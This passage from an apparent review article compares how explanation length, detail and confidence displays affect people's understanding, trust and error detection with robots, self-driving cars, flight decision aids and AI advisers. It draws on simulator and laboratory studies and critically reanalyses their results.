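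For example, the scout robot might recharge before a search so that it can reach the cellar, open the door and scan the room, which will clear the building. The minimally complete explanation is that it is recharging to fill its battery, because scanning the cellar will clear the building. This explanation omits the step of opening the cellar door, where the plan will fail if the door is locked.

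Madumal and colleagues chose the first link because it gives the immediate reason for the action, and the last because psychological research suggests that people explain actions mainly by their goals. They accept that other choices are possible. Their method also has a contrastive version, which gives only the differences between the chosen action and an alternative. One such explanation is that an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II builds a supply depot instead of a barracks because it has fewer depots than it needs to destroy enemy units and buildings. They tested this version with 120 people.

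A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), suggests that the middle of the chain matters to people. Its 30 participants wrote 240 explanations of what game-playing agents were doing, and mostly mentioned a future action that the current one made possible, such as attacking after training marines. In the scout's case, that could be opening the cellar door. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone has to supply the graph of causes and effects in advance, which is a practical limit. If the graph is wrong, an explanation of any length may be wrong too.

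### Soundness and completeness

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving things out or by simplifying them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish the two. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth").

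"I braked because there was an obstacle" is sound but incomplete. A driver who hears it may wrongly infer "I brake whenever there is an obstacle", which is unsound because the car ignores some obstacles. Although {O, N} guarantees the decision, it is also incomplete because it omits the car's separate rule for wet roads.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. The recommender combined 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of those trees, while the least sound showed a single tree with one feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations added an overview of the process, more of the similar listeners used to choose the artists, and the system's confidence, such as 93% confidence that the participant would like a song.

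People given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding the system. People given complete but unsound explanations had the three lowest scores for trust in the explanations, and one of them couldn't see why loudness kept coming up. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the poorest understanding. Only two participants mentioned the confidence figures, once each. With four or five people per group and only music at stake, the study is suggestive at best. It also measured whether people understood the recommender, but not whether they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

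Operators can't see a remote underwater vehicle, and communication with it is poor, so the interface has to infer why the vehicle is doing something. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar trade-off here, between giving every possible reason ("completeness") and giving only those with very high confidence ("soundness"). Its interface labels each reason as high confidence (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low.

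In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. The interface gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again later, the interface gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. If the interface had reported only high-confidence reasons, it could not have answered the first time. The confidence levels apply only to the reasons, since the spiralling itself is not in doubt.

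In *Explainable Autonomy*, the same team (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) then compared three styles of explanation with 21 people who work on underwater vehicles. (They used "soundness" to mean the amount of detail, unlike Kulesza.) Ratings of understanding were highest for several possible reasons in a few words each, averaging 5.9 out of 7, against 5.3 for several detailed reasons and 5.0 for one detailed reason. The single reason was always the most likely at the time, and it conveyed what the vehicle was doing least well when the most likely reason later changed. Each group had only seven people, who rated their own understanding, but the result suggests that a short explanation should describe each reason in fewer words before leaving any out.

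### Confidence and length

The length of a sufficient reason depends on how many facts it takes to fix the decision, not on how likely the decision is to be right. The braking rule alone produces reasons of three lengths:

| Situation | Decision | Shortest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | Don't brake | No obstacle |
| Near obstacle, dry road, low speed | Brake | Obstacle, near |
| Distant obstacle, wet road, high speed | Brake | Obstacle, wet road, high speed |

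The car could report 98% confidence in all three. The policy for AI agents is a larger example. It is equally definite whether it blocks or allows a request, but the minimal reasons for the two decisions differ in size. Minimal reasons for blocking a request have two or three facts, because one rule is enough to block it. Minimal reasons for allowing a request have three to six, because they have to rule out all eight blocking rules.

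Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, studied trained models that report confidence. On one dataset, average confidence was 84% for both possible answers, but minimal reasons, which were not necessarily the shortest, averaged 6.5 facts for one answer and 3.5 for the other. In another case, a model classified a person with 98% confidence, and 5 of the 14 facts about that person were enough to fix the answer. With different values for the other nine facts, however, the model's confidence in the same answer could be as low as 51%. A user who sees "98%" beside those five facts could easily think that they account for that confidence. A different set of six facts guaranteed at least 89% confidence.

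Explanation size and model confidence can still be related. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) used explanation size to detect errors in reading handwritten digits and traffic signs, and found it competitive with the model's confidence. A designer who shows a long explanation only when confidence is low loses this way of detecting errors.

High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a short explanation is complete, and an incomplete one can hide an error made with high confidence. Suppose the car's sensor wrongly reports that a dry road is wet, so the car brakes hard for a distant obstacle. The explanation "Braking: obstacle ahead, 98% confident" is accurate, and the driver can see the obstacle. Only the full explanation mentions a wet road, which the driver can see is wrong.

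If a rule is right but a misread fact leads it to the wrong decision, every sufficient reason for that decision contains at least one false fact. If all the facts in a reason were true, the rule would have reached the same decision without the misreading, and the decision would have been right. A driver who could check every fact in a sufficient reason would therefore catch all such errors, though a longer reason would take longer to check. With a reason that is sufficient only with high probability, the driver could check every fact and still miss an error. If the rule itself is wrong, for example because its designers did not account for ice, every fact in the reason can be true and the car can still fail to brake.

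## Simulator experiments with robots, cars and aircraft

Wang and colleagues compared messages that gave a scout robot's decision alone with two slightly fuller kinds of message. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the 140 who completed the study. Each person searched a simulated town with the robot on three missions of eight buildings each. Protective gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, and a player who died had to search the town again from the beginning.

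Some players had a robot that was right about every building. The others had a robot with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it called some dangerous buildings safe and was wrong about one building in six. Each player's robot gave the same type of message throughout: its decision alone, its decision with a confidence figure ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or its decision with what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had picked up.

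| Robot | Message | Correct decisions | Advice followed | Missions completed | Trust (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Decision only | 71.9% | 74.2% | 52.2% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Faulty | With confidence | 91.9% | 84.6% | 97.1% | 6.15 | 5.51 |
| Faulty | With observations | 87.0% | 81.5% | 93.7% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Reliable | Decision only | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 6.39 | 5.82 |
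| Reliable | With confidence | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% | 6.18 | 5.53 |
| Reliable | With observations | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 6.57 | 6.27 |

With the faulty robot, both fuller messages significantly improved everything in the table except how often players followed the advice. With the reliable robot, the messages made no significant difference.

A player who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right a little over 80% of the time. Players who saw only its decisions did worse than that. They probably learned that it made mistakes but couldn't tell which decisions were wrong, so they also rejected good advice. Players who saw the confidence figure did better than if they had always obeyed, even though they followed the robot about as often as it was right. They tended to ignore it when it was wrong, which can't be seen from how often they agreed with it.

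The confidence figure was useful because it fell when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up hostile talk, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. A player could then use a simple rule, such as ignoring any verdict below 75%, without understanding how the sensors worked.

This also means the experiment hardly tested confident errors. If the gunmen had kept quiet, the microphone would have given no warning, and both the confidence figure and the observations could have looked reassuring.

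A confidence figure can't reveal a broken camera, but players who saw only that figure rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making at 5.51, almost as high as the 5.71 from those who saw the observations. Wang and colleagues find this concerning, but they didn't test what either group knew about the robot, so it's unclear how many of the players who saw the observations identified the fault.

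The experiment was also too small to show whether confidence and observations work equally well. The difference between 91.9% and 87.0% was not significant, but those groups had only 19 and 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. No group received both kinds of information. With the reliable robot, players who saw confidence figures made somewhat fewer correct decisions than those who saw the decision alone. This could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if a figure like 78% made some players doubt correct advice.

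The trust scores are harder to interpret. Once the faulty robot reported its confidence, players trusted it about as much as the reliable one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable, because a faulty robot is more useful if it shows when it is uncertain. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed data from a version of the experiment with eight robots. Players with the same robot received the same scripted advice, so any difference in how their missions went came from their own choices. Players who chose better rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, so trust in the robot may partly reflect the player's own good decisions. The link with ratings of the robot's ability, which is what the trust scores in the table measure, was unclear, partly because only 78 people had complete ratings.

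### Longer and shorter messages

The scout's extra messages were only a sentence or two long. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out a broader scheme for deciding what a machine should show its operator. The first level covers the machine's current actions and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third what it expects to happen. For the scout, these could be its verdict, its sensor readings, and a forecast such as a 33% chance of injury without protective gear. In a summary of later simulations, Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that operators performed better with more transparent machines and found them more trustworthy. But each level adds a different kind of information as well as more of it, so these results don't show that a longer message is better in itself.

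In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) analysed responses from 238 people who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot at a petrol station. The robot failed in five of the seven videos. Participants said what they thought had gone wrong and how sure they were, then read the robot's explanation and answered again. A control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal.

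The table shows the messages for a robot with a low battery, and the results across all five failures compared with the control group.

| Content of the message | Words | Identifying the fault | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could not follow its path | 11 | No improvement | No clear change |
| It could not follow its path because power was low | 21 | Improved | Rose |
| It set out, slowed, stopped and could not continue | 32 | No improvement | Rose |
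| It set out, slowed and stopped because power was low | 45 | Improved | Rose |

The history of the mission made people more confident but slightly worse at finding the fault, though not significantly so. The 32-word message described what viewers had already seen in the video, and they seem to have taken the repetition as confirmation. A shorter message that named the cause did help them find the fault.

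Trust was highest among people who read the longest message, which gave both the history and the cause. It was significantly higher than in the control group or among those who read the 11-word message. A designer who considered only trust might therefore choose the longest message, although a 21-word message also helped people find the fault. Robb and colleagues note that their participants were not experts and that expert operators might find the longest message too wordy.

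Longer explanations sometimes include information the user needs later. Gurney and colleagues describe a second scout experiment in which the robot learned from its mistakes during a single mission of 45 buildings. One version of the robot gave only its verdict. Another added the reason, such as traces of dangerous chemicals. A third also reported what it had learned after each building, including whether it would make the same recommendation given the same readings again. Players with the third robot followed its advice more often and made more correct decisions than players with either of the other two.

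Reading about a mistake comes too late to help a player in the building where it happened. But if the robot says it will give the same advice next time, a player who has just seen that advice fail knows when to be careful.

### Detail under time pressure

Time pressure seems an obvious reason to shorten a message. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, tested this with 60 engineering students who steered a real telepresence robot, a screen and cameras on wheels, around obstacles in a mock clinic. Half of them had 70 seconds for each obstacle and half had no limit. Every student tried three kinds of guidance:

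- The most detailed gave eight separate instructions, such as "Turn left 90 degrees" and "Move forward", each after the student had completed the one before.
- The intermediate kind combined them into four, such as "Turn left and move forward", also given one at a time.
- The briefest gave all the turns at once, in a single sentence, before the student started.

Without a time limit, students had fewer collisions, made fewer wrong movements and asked for less help with the eight instructions than with the four. They took about as long and trusted the robot about as much with either set. With the time limit, Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets on any measure. Students did worst with the single sentence, with or without the time limit.

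This doesn't show that a shorter explanation is enough when time is short, or even that the time limit mattered. The difference was significant in one group and not in the other, but chance could have produced either result, and the researchers did not directly compare the size of the effect in the two groups. Students under time pressure didn't clearly want less detail. In interviews, 43% of them preferred the eight instructions and 40% the four. Some said that detail calmed them, while others said it slowed them down.

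The poor results for the single sentence may have had more to do with its timing than its length. Students had to remember four turns while steering, whereas the other two kinds of guidance gave each step when they needed it. All three told students what to do without giving reasons, so the results apply to explanations only by analogy. Still, they suggest that designers should consider splitting a detailed message into steps before shortening it.

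### Answering only the question asked

Another way to shorten an explanation is to answer a narrower question. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* applies this to programs that choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and preferences. In its example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, is out of her office (so her coffee machine is unavailable) and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to paying at a shop. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two of those parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use it. This answer is shorter because the question is narrower, and it need not be a minimal sufficient reason in the formal sense.

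The same paper reports a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Of the 161 responses, 104 passed checks for attention and consistency. Participants read three short scenarios for each machine, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. On a five-point scale, median trust among people given contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians were between 3.0 and 3.2 with full explanations and between 3.3 and 3.5 with none. Only the difference between contrastive and full explanations was significant.

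In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less likely to think that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* suggests that a long or complicated explanation may reduce confidence. But when participants later saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side, they preferred the full one in those two scenarios. In one of them, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Readers who had never thought of tossing it may have found this irrelevant.

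The machines in these scenarios were behaving correctly, so a drop in confidence is a drawback of the full explanation. If a machine were making a mistake, the same drop could be useful. The survey can't show whether full explanations make people better at telling when a machine is wrong or just more doubtful. Participants also didn't have to act on their answers.

### Cars that describe what they see

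Vague explanations appeal to designers because they are often short and hard to prove wrong. A car that announces a "vehicle" ahead is right whether it is a car, a van or a bicycle. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied how such explanations affect passengers. In a driving simulator at Oxford, 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each took three rides of about four minutes in a self-driving car that explained its actions aloud.

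On one ride the explanations were vague. They used "road users" for pedestrians and "traffic sign" for every traffic light, without giving its colour. On the other two rides the explanations were specific, and their errors revealed what the car had misidentified. One of these rides had 1 wrong explanation out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. For example, the car might mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, or the light might be green when the explanation for moving was that it was switched off. None of these errors affected the driving, which was lawful and free of collisions on all three rides.

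| Explanations | Perceived safety (1–7) | Anxiety (1–7) | Urge to take over (1–7) | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 in 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 in 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

(Passengers pressed a button when the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They couldn't actually take control.)

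Passengers felt about as safe on the ride with vague explanations as on the ride with specific explanations and one error, although the researchers had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer. Some complained that the vague explanations were hard to understand, and one wanted to know whether the light was red or green. Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride where half of the explanations were wrong than on either of the others.

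Vague explanations hid errors without making passengers any more comfortable than specific explanations that were nearly always right. One passenger said that general words like "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because what it said was correct. But the car could have misidentified half the objects on the road and given the same explanations, and passengers would have had no reason to worry until a misidentification affected the driving.

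Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied how wrong explanations affect people's opinion of a self-driving car. They showed 232 people, mostly young adults, videos of 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions, in which the driving was identical but the car's explanation changed. As the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, it might say that it was braking for a pedestrian, braking for a cyclist, or merging right because of a cyclist.

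| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on it in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the car's driving fell even though the driving was the same. When the car misstated its action, confidence fell by almost another half point if the stated action would have caused an accident. Kaufman and colleagues call the drop in confidence surprising, but it isn't obviously a mistake by the viewers. A car that says it is merging while it brakes may have faulty software, and a viewer who has seen it for only 20 seconds has little evidence that it will go on driving well.

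The errors were also unusually easy to notice because people saw the same scene with and without them. On the longer Oxford rides, one error among 22 explanations had no detectable effect on anxiety or perceived safety.

Both studies help explain why a designer might prefer minimal explanations for the wrong reason, to protect a system's reputation without correcting its errors. Specific explanations give a system more chances to say something false, and people think less of it when it does. Neither car reported its confidence, so it's unclear whether "probably a cyclist" would have hurt the car's reputation less than "a cyclist" when the object was a pedestrian.

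### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

Pilots and drivers may have only seconds to use an explanation, which makes a confidence display attractive. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one with 30 instructor pilots in a motion flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a decision aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other fifteen also saw a continually updated display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

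Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls (sudden losses of lift) caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. McGuirl and Sarter argue that operators misjudge when to follow automated advice partly because they know only its overall reliability. That figure, like the scout's 86% for every building, doesn't show when the advice is more or less likely to be right.

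The reversals matter because a pilot who has followed bad advice may still have time to recover, so an updated confidence figure can be useful even if it arrives too late to prevent the first mistake. In the scout experiment, by contrast, a player who entered a dangerous building without protective gear died and had no chance to recover. No group in the pilot experiment saw the reasons behind the advice, so the experiment supports showing confidence for each case but does not establish that confidence alone is enough.

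A car that steers itself most of the time may still need its driver to take over. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, warn that a driver who believes the automation is infallible may misuse it, with severe consequences when it fails. Showing the driver how uncertain the automation is could correct that belief.

Kunze et al. (2019), in *Automation transparency*, studied a display that used an animated heartbeat to show several levels of uncertainty. It helped drivers calibrate their trust and understand the situation before a critical event, and their takeovers were safer. Eye tracking suggested that they adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But the display also significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks.

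So even reading a confidence figure takes effort. The earlier calculation assumed that the user had already seen the confidence and was deciding whether to open an explanation. A driver who has to keep checking a display may look hundreds of times and find that confidence is high before it drops. These interruptions partly defeat the purpose of automation that is supposed to free the driver for other tasks.

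### Stakes, practice and rare errors

Simulators are well suited to isolating the effect of a message. The experimenter knows which buildings are dangerous, can repeat the same drive with different explanations, and can let people make mistakes that would be fatal in reality without anyone being hurt. Kaufman and colleagues, for example, showed people the same near-collision three times and changed only the words, which would have been nearly impossible on a real road.

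Simulators make mistakes safe, but that also gives participants less reason to avoid them. In the scout experiment, a player who died lost only time. Suppose that restarting a mission took four minutes. If the robot reported 95% confidence that a building was safe, entering without protective gear would lose the player an average of 12 seconds (5% of 240), while using the gear would always take 60. The player should use the gear only when confidence is below 75%. A soldier at a real door would need far higher confidence to enter without it. A player who acts on the robot's confidence without asking for more information may therefore be responding sensibly to the game, and might behave quite differently if the danger were real.

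Most participants were also new to the systems they were using. Of the 140 people in the scout experiment, 4 had worked with an automated squad member before. Only 2 of the 39 passengers at Oxford had ridden in a self-driving car, both for research. Kumar and colleagues expect people to need less detail as they become familiar with a task, which would make novices' preference for detail a poor guide to what experienced operators need. McGuirl and Sarter's instructor pilots are an exception, although they too used the decision aid only in a simulator.

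Short sessions also can't show whether people pay less attention to explanations over time. Someone who reads every explanation on a four-minute ride might ignore them after a month of uneventful commuting. The same could happen to a person who approves a software agent's actions all day.

Errors in these experiments were also far more common than they would be in a system that deserves high confidence. The faulty scout was wrong about one building in six. If it had been wrong about only one in 200, as a calibrated robot reporting 99.5% confidence would be, the 140 players would have met about 17 errors in the 3,360 buildings they visited over three missions. That is about 6 errors for each of the three messages, too few to show whether one message helps players catch more errors than another. Researchers have to make such errors much more frequent to study them in a session of an hour or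 two, but people who have just seen a robot fail several times are likely to be more careful than people who have almost never seen it fail.

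## Laboratory experiments that vary confidence and explanation together

Short on-screen tasks yield far more decisions than a simulator. A participant can judge 40 or 50 cases in half an hour, and the experimenter can vary both the confidence figure and the explanation. The decisive comparison is how often users accept errors reported with high confidence when the explanation is minimal and when it is detailed.

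### Confidence scores and feature explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed alone before choosing whether to keep their answer or use a model's. Half of the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, such as 9 times out of 10. Each participant judged eight cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

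People who saw the confidence figure used the model's answer more often when confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it used the answer about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the figure didn't make people's final decisions more accurate. The cases where the model had low confidence were hard for people too, and their own answers were less accurate than the model's even in those cases, so knowing when to doubt the model didn't help them find a better answer.

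In a second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of how far each fact had moved the prediction, but no confidence figure. They used the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level, as if they had seen no explanation. In principle, they could have estimated the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a prediction is uncertain when the bars for and against it nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the main reason looked sensible. Being married is a plausible reason to predict a higher income, whether the model's confidence is 55% or 95%.

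This second experiment had only nine participants, whom the researchers compared with nine who had seen confidence and nine who had seen neither confidence nor an explanation. No participant saw both. The paper doesn't report confident errors separately. The model's confidence was well calibrated, so nine people judging eight cases each in the top confidence band would have seen only about four errors in total.

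A much larger experiment gave a confidence figure to everyone who had AI advice and tested what explanations added to it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to classify 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer 20 questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions. The main groups, of about 100 people each, differed in what they saw besides the AI's answer and confidence:

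- One group saw nothing more.
- Another saw the case for the AI's answer. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that most supported it. For law questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences.
- A third saw the case for the AI's answer and the case for the runner-up.
- An adaptive group saw the case for one answer when the AI's confidence was high, and for two when it was low.

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over confidence alone. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with confidence alone and 88% with the AI's answer explained. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer had two opposite effects that are not visible in the average. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its advice in general.

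The book reviews were an exception, since people did about 5% better on the ones the AI got wrong when they saw its answer explained. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes made participants warier of the AI.

The adaptive explanations worked partly as intended. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low and they saw explanations for both sides. But they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

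In both review tasks, when the AI's confidence was above about 89%, the adaptive design showed only the highlights supporting the AI's answer, so it could do little about errors. Above that cut-off, the AI classified 24 of 25 reviews correctly, and on the remaining one the highlights supported the wrong answer.

The experiment therefore collected the data for the decisive comparison, since separate groups judged that same review with different amounts of explanation. The paper splits agreement by the AI's confidence, and accuracy by whether the AI was right, but it never splits the results by both confidence and correctness. Anyone could do this, because the data are public. However, one review per task would not be enough to separate the effect of the explanation from the peculiarities of that review.

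### Better understanding without better decisions

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, repeated the income task with the threshold raised to 100,000 dollars to allow for inflation. They compared four levels of assistance, each of which included everything in the level before:

1. the model's prediction
2. its confidence in that prediction
3. the share of people in each income group that the model classifies correctly
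4. charts of how much each fact counted, for this person and for the model in general

The abstract lists 120 participants, but the methods section lists 112. The number analysed was almost certainly 112. The age and sex breakdowns both add up to 112, and the 64.3% score for the group with explanations fits 18 people out of 28, which is a quarter of 112. No whole number of people out of 30, a quarter of 120, gives that percentage.

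Participants answered alone, then saw the assistance and gave a final answer. The researchers had picked cases that people found easy or hard and on which the model's confidence was high (at least 80%) or low (below 65%). Each participant judged four cases of each combination.

Participants exceeded the model's own accuracy of 75% when they saw its confidence along with its prediction, but not when they saw the prediction alone. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The gains came mainly from cases in which the participant was unsure and the model's confidence was high.

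Explanations helped people understand the model. In a test at the end, 18 of the 28 people who had seen explanations could say which fact had mattered most to a particular prediction, and nobody in the other groups could. The explanation group was also better at predicting the model's answers and at saying what change to a person's details would reverse a prediction. Someone diagnosing or repairing a system needs this kind of knowledge, but it didn't make the group better at judging whether a prediction was wrong.

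One result suggests that explanations may have made confident errors harder to resist. When the participant and the model were both confident, accuracy fell slightly after people saw the model's assistance, and the fall was significant only in the group with explanations. Because there were only two possible answers, the net fall suggests that some people gave up a right answer to match the model's wrong one.

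The evidence is weak, though. Four groups and four combinations of confidence gave 16 chances for a significant result to appear by luck. The paper also doesn't test whether the fall was larger with explanations than with confidence alone, or report how often people followed the model when it was confident and wrong.

The third level of assistance added just two numbers, and they seem to have changed which confident predictions people followed. Participants learned that the model correctly classified 91% of people earning less than 100,000 dollars but was much less accurate for people earning more. When participants were unsure and the model's confidence was high, they switched to a prediction of "less" 89% of the time and to a prediction of "more" 41% of the time. When they were shown the model's confidence without these numbers, the figures were 60% and 57%.

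It is less clear whether they were right to make this distinction. The numbers are the share of high earners the model finds, not the share of its "more" predictions that are right. Suppose a model correctly predicts "more" for 40 of 100 high earners and wrongly predicts it for 2 other people. It has found only 40% of the high earners, but 40 of its 42 "more" predictions are right, so a user would be wrong to distrust them.

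### Whether the type of explanation matters less at high confidence

If a minimal explanation is enough at high confidence, the choice of explanation should matter less there than at low confidence. Cau and Spano (2025) provide a test of this idea in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, which reanalyses data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with advice from an AI. Some had seen a local explanation, which showed how much each fact about the applicant counted, and others had seen a "model-centric" explanation, such as a rule describing how the AI decides.

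When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a right decision by 2.83, and a local explanation multiplied them by 1.46. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so multiplying even odds by 2.83 gives a 74% chance.) The regression coefficients imply roughly these rates of right decisions:

| AI's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
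|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

(The paper itself gives a lower figure, about 6%, for the benefit of local explanations.)

The local explanation helped about as much at high confidence as at low. The interaction, which multiplies the 1.46 when confidence is high, was 1.06, where 1 means no change. If the type of explanation had stopped mattering at high confidence, the interaction would have been about 0.68, enough to cancel the 1.46. The result is evidence against the idea that explanation type stops mattering at high confidence, but it is not conclusive. The standard error gives a 95% range of about 0.75 to 1.51, so most of the benefit could still disappear at high confidence.

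The study also had no confidence-only group, because every participant saw some kind of explanation. The closest thing to a minimal explanation was the model-centric explanation in the loan task, a rule that predicted the AI's decision at least 95% of the time. Such a rule is essentially a 0.95-sufficient reason.

These results are also limited to correct advice, where following the AI is always the right decision. An explanation that made people more compliant would therefore score as well as one that made them more discerning. Cau and Spano tested overreliance separately, but only on 133 decisions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Local explanations reduced the copying of these errors from about 28% to 11% among people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among those who scored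 high. The regression table implies much higher rates, so the directions of these effects are more dependable than their sizes.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports the original loan experiment, which divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's advice and confidence, and the other four also saw an explanation, with a different kind for each group. The AI was confidently wrong on two of the eight loans in the main session, so each group made about 96 decisions on those loans.

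People followed the AI much more often when its confidence was high, and explanations didn't significantly change this. But the analysis pairs explanations with confidence and, separately, with whether the AI was right, without combining all three. Explanations could make people much better at telling good confident advice from bad without changing how often they follow confident advice overall, and averaging could hide this important effect.

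The same difficulty arises in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment that also forms the last chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and a certainty figure. One group saw only this information, a second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between its sources. Everyone could click to read the two documents the model had used. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

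| Verdicts | Used with certainty only | Used with verdict explained | Used with uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High certainty | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and neither was any interaction with certainty or with whether the verdict was right. People who saw only the certainty figure did about as well as the others, but they made up for the missing explanation by reading more. Of these people, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. A minimal explanation may have been enough here because the evidence was one click away, which made the verdict easy to check.

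For two of the eight claims, the verdict was wrong but stated with high certainty, which gives about 140 decisions in each group. The main results combine these decisions with others. The "wrong" row also includes low-certainty errors, and the "high certainty" row also includes correct verdicts.

"High" certainty also meant only a figure above 50%. The researchers calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread between possible answers, which doesn't directly give the chance of being right. In one example, the model judged a claim about windmills to be false with 31% certainty. If 31% were the probability that the verdict was right, "true" would have been the better verdict. Cau and Spano used a similar score for the loans, where high confidence meant 68% to 85%. Neither experiment tested the 95% or 99% levels at which a designer might consider leaving out an explanation.

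### What people say they use

Some people treat high confidence as a reason to stop checking. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, and 90 mentioned its confidence. Of those 90, 24 described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. One accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. Under the decision model, such a rule makes sense when confidence is calibrated and errors do little harm, but anyone who follows it accepts every error the AI makes above the cut-off.

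Participants in the loan experiment shifted their attention in a similar way. When confidence was high, they ranked the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy as more important to their decision than the explanation. When confidence was low, they ranked the explanation about as important as the other information.

Experienced people who can compare several systems may behave differently. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 skilled trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions that players and agents worked on together, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and then chose a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

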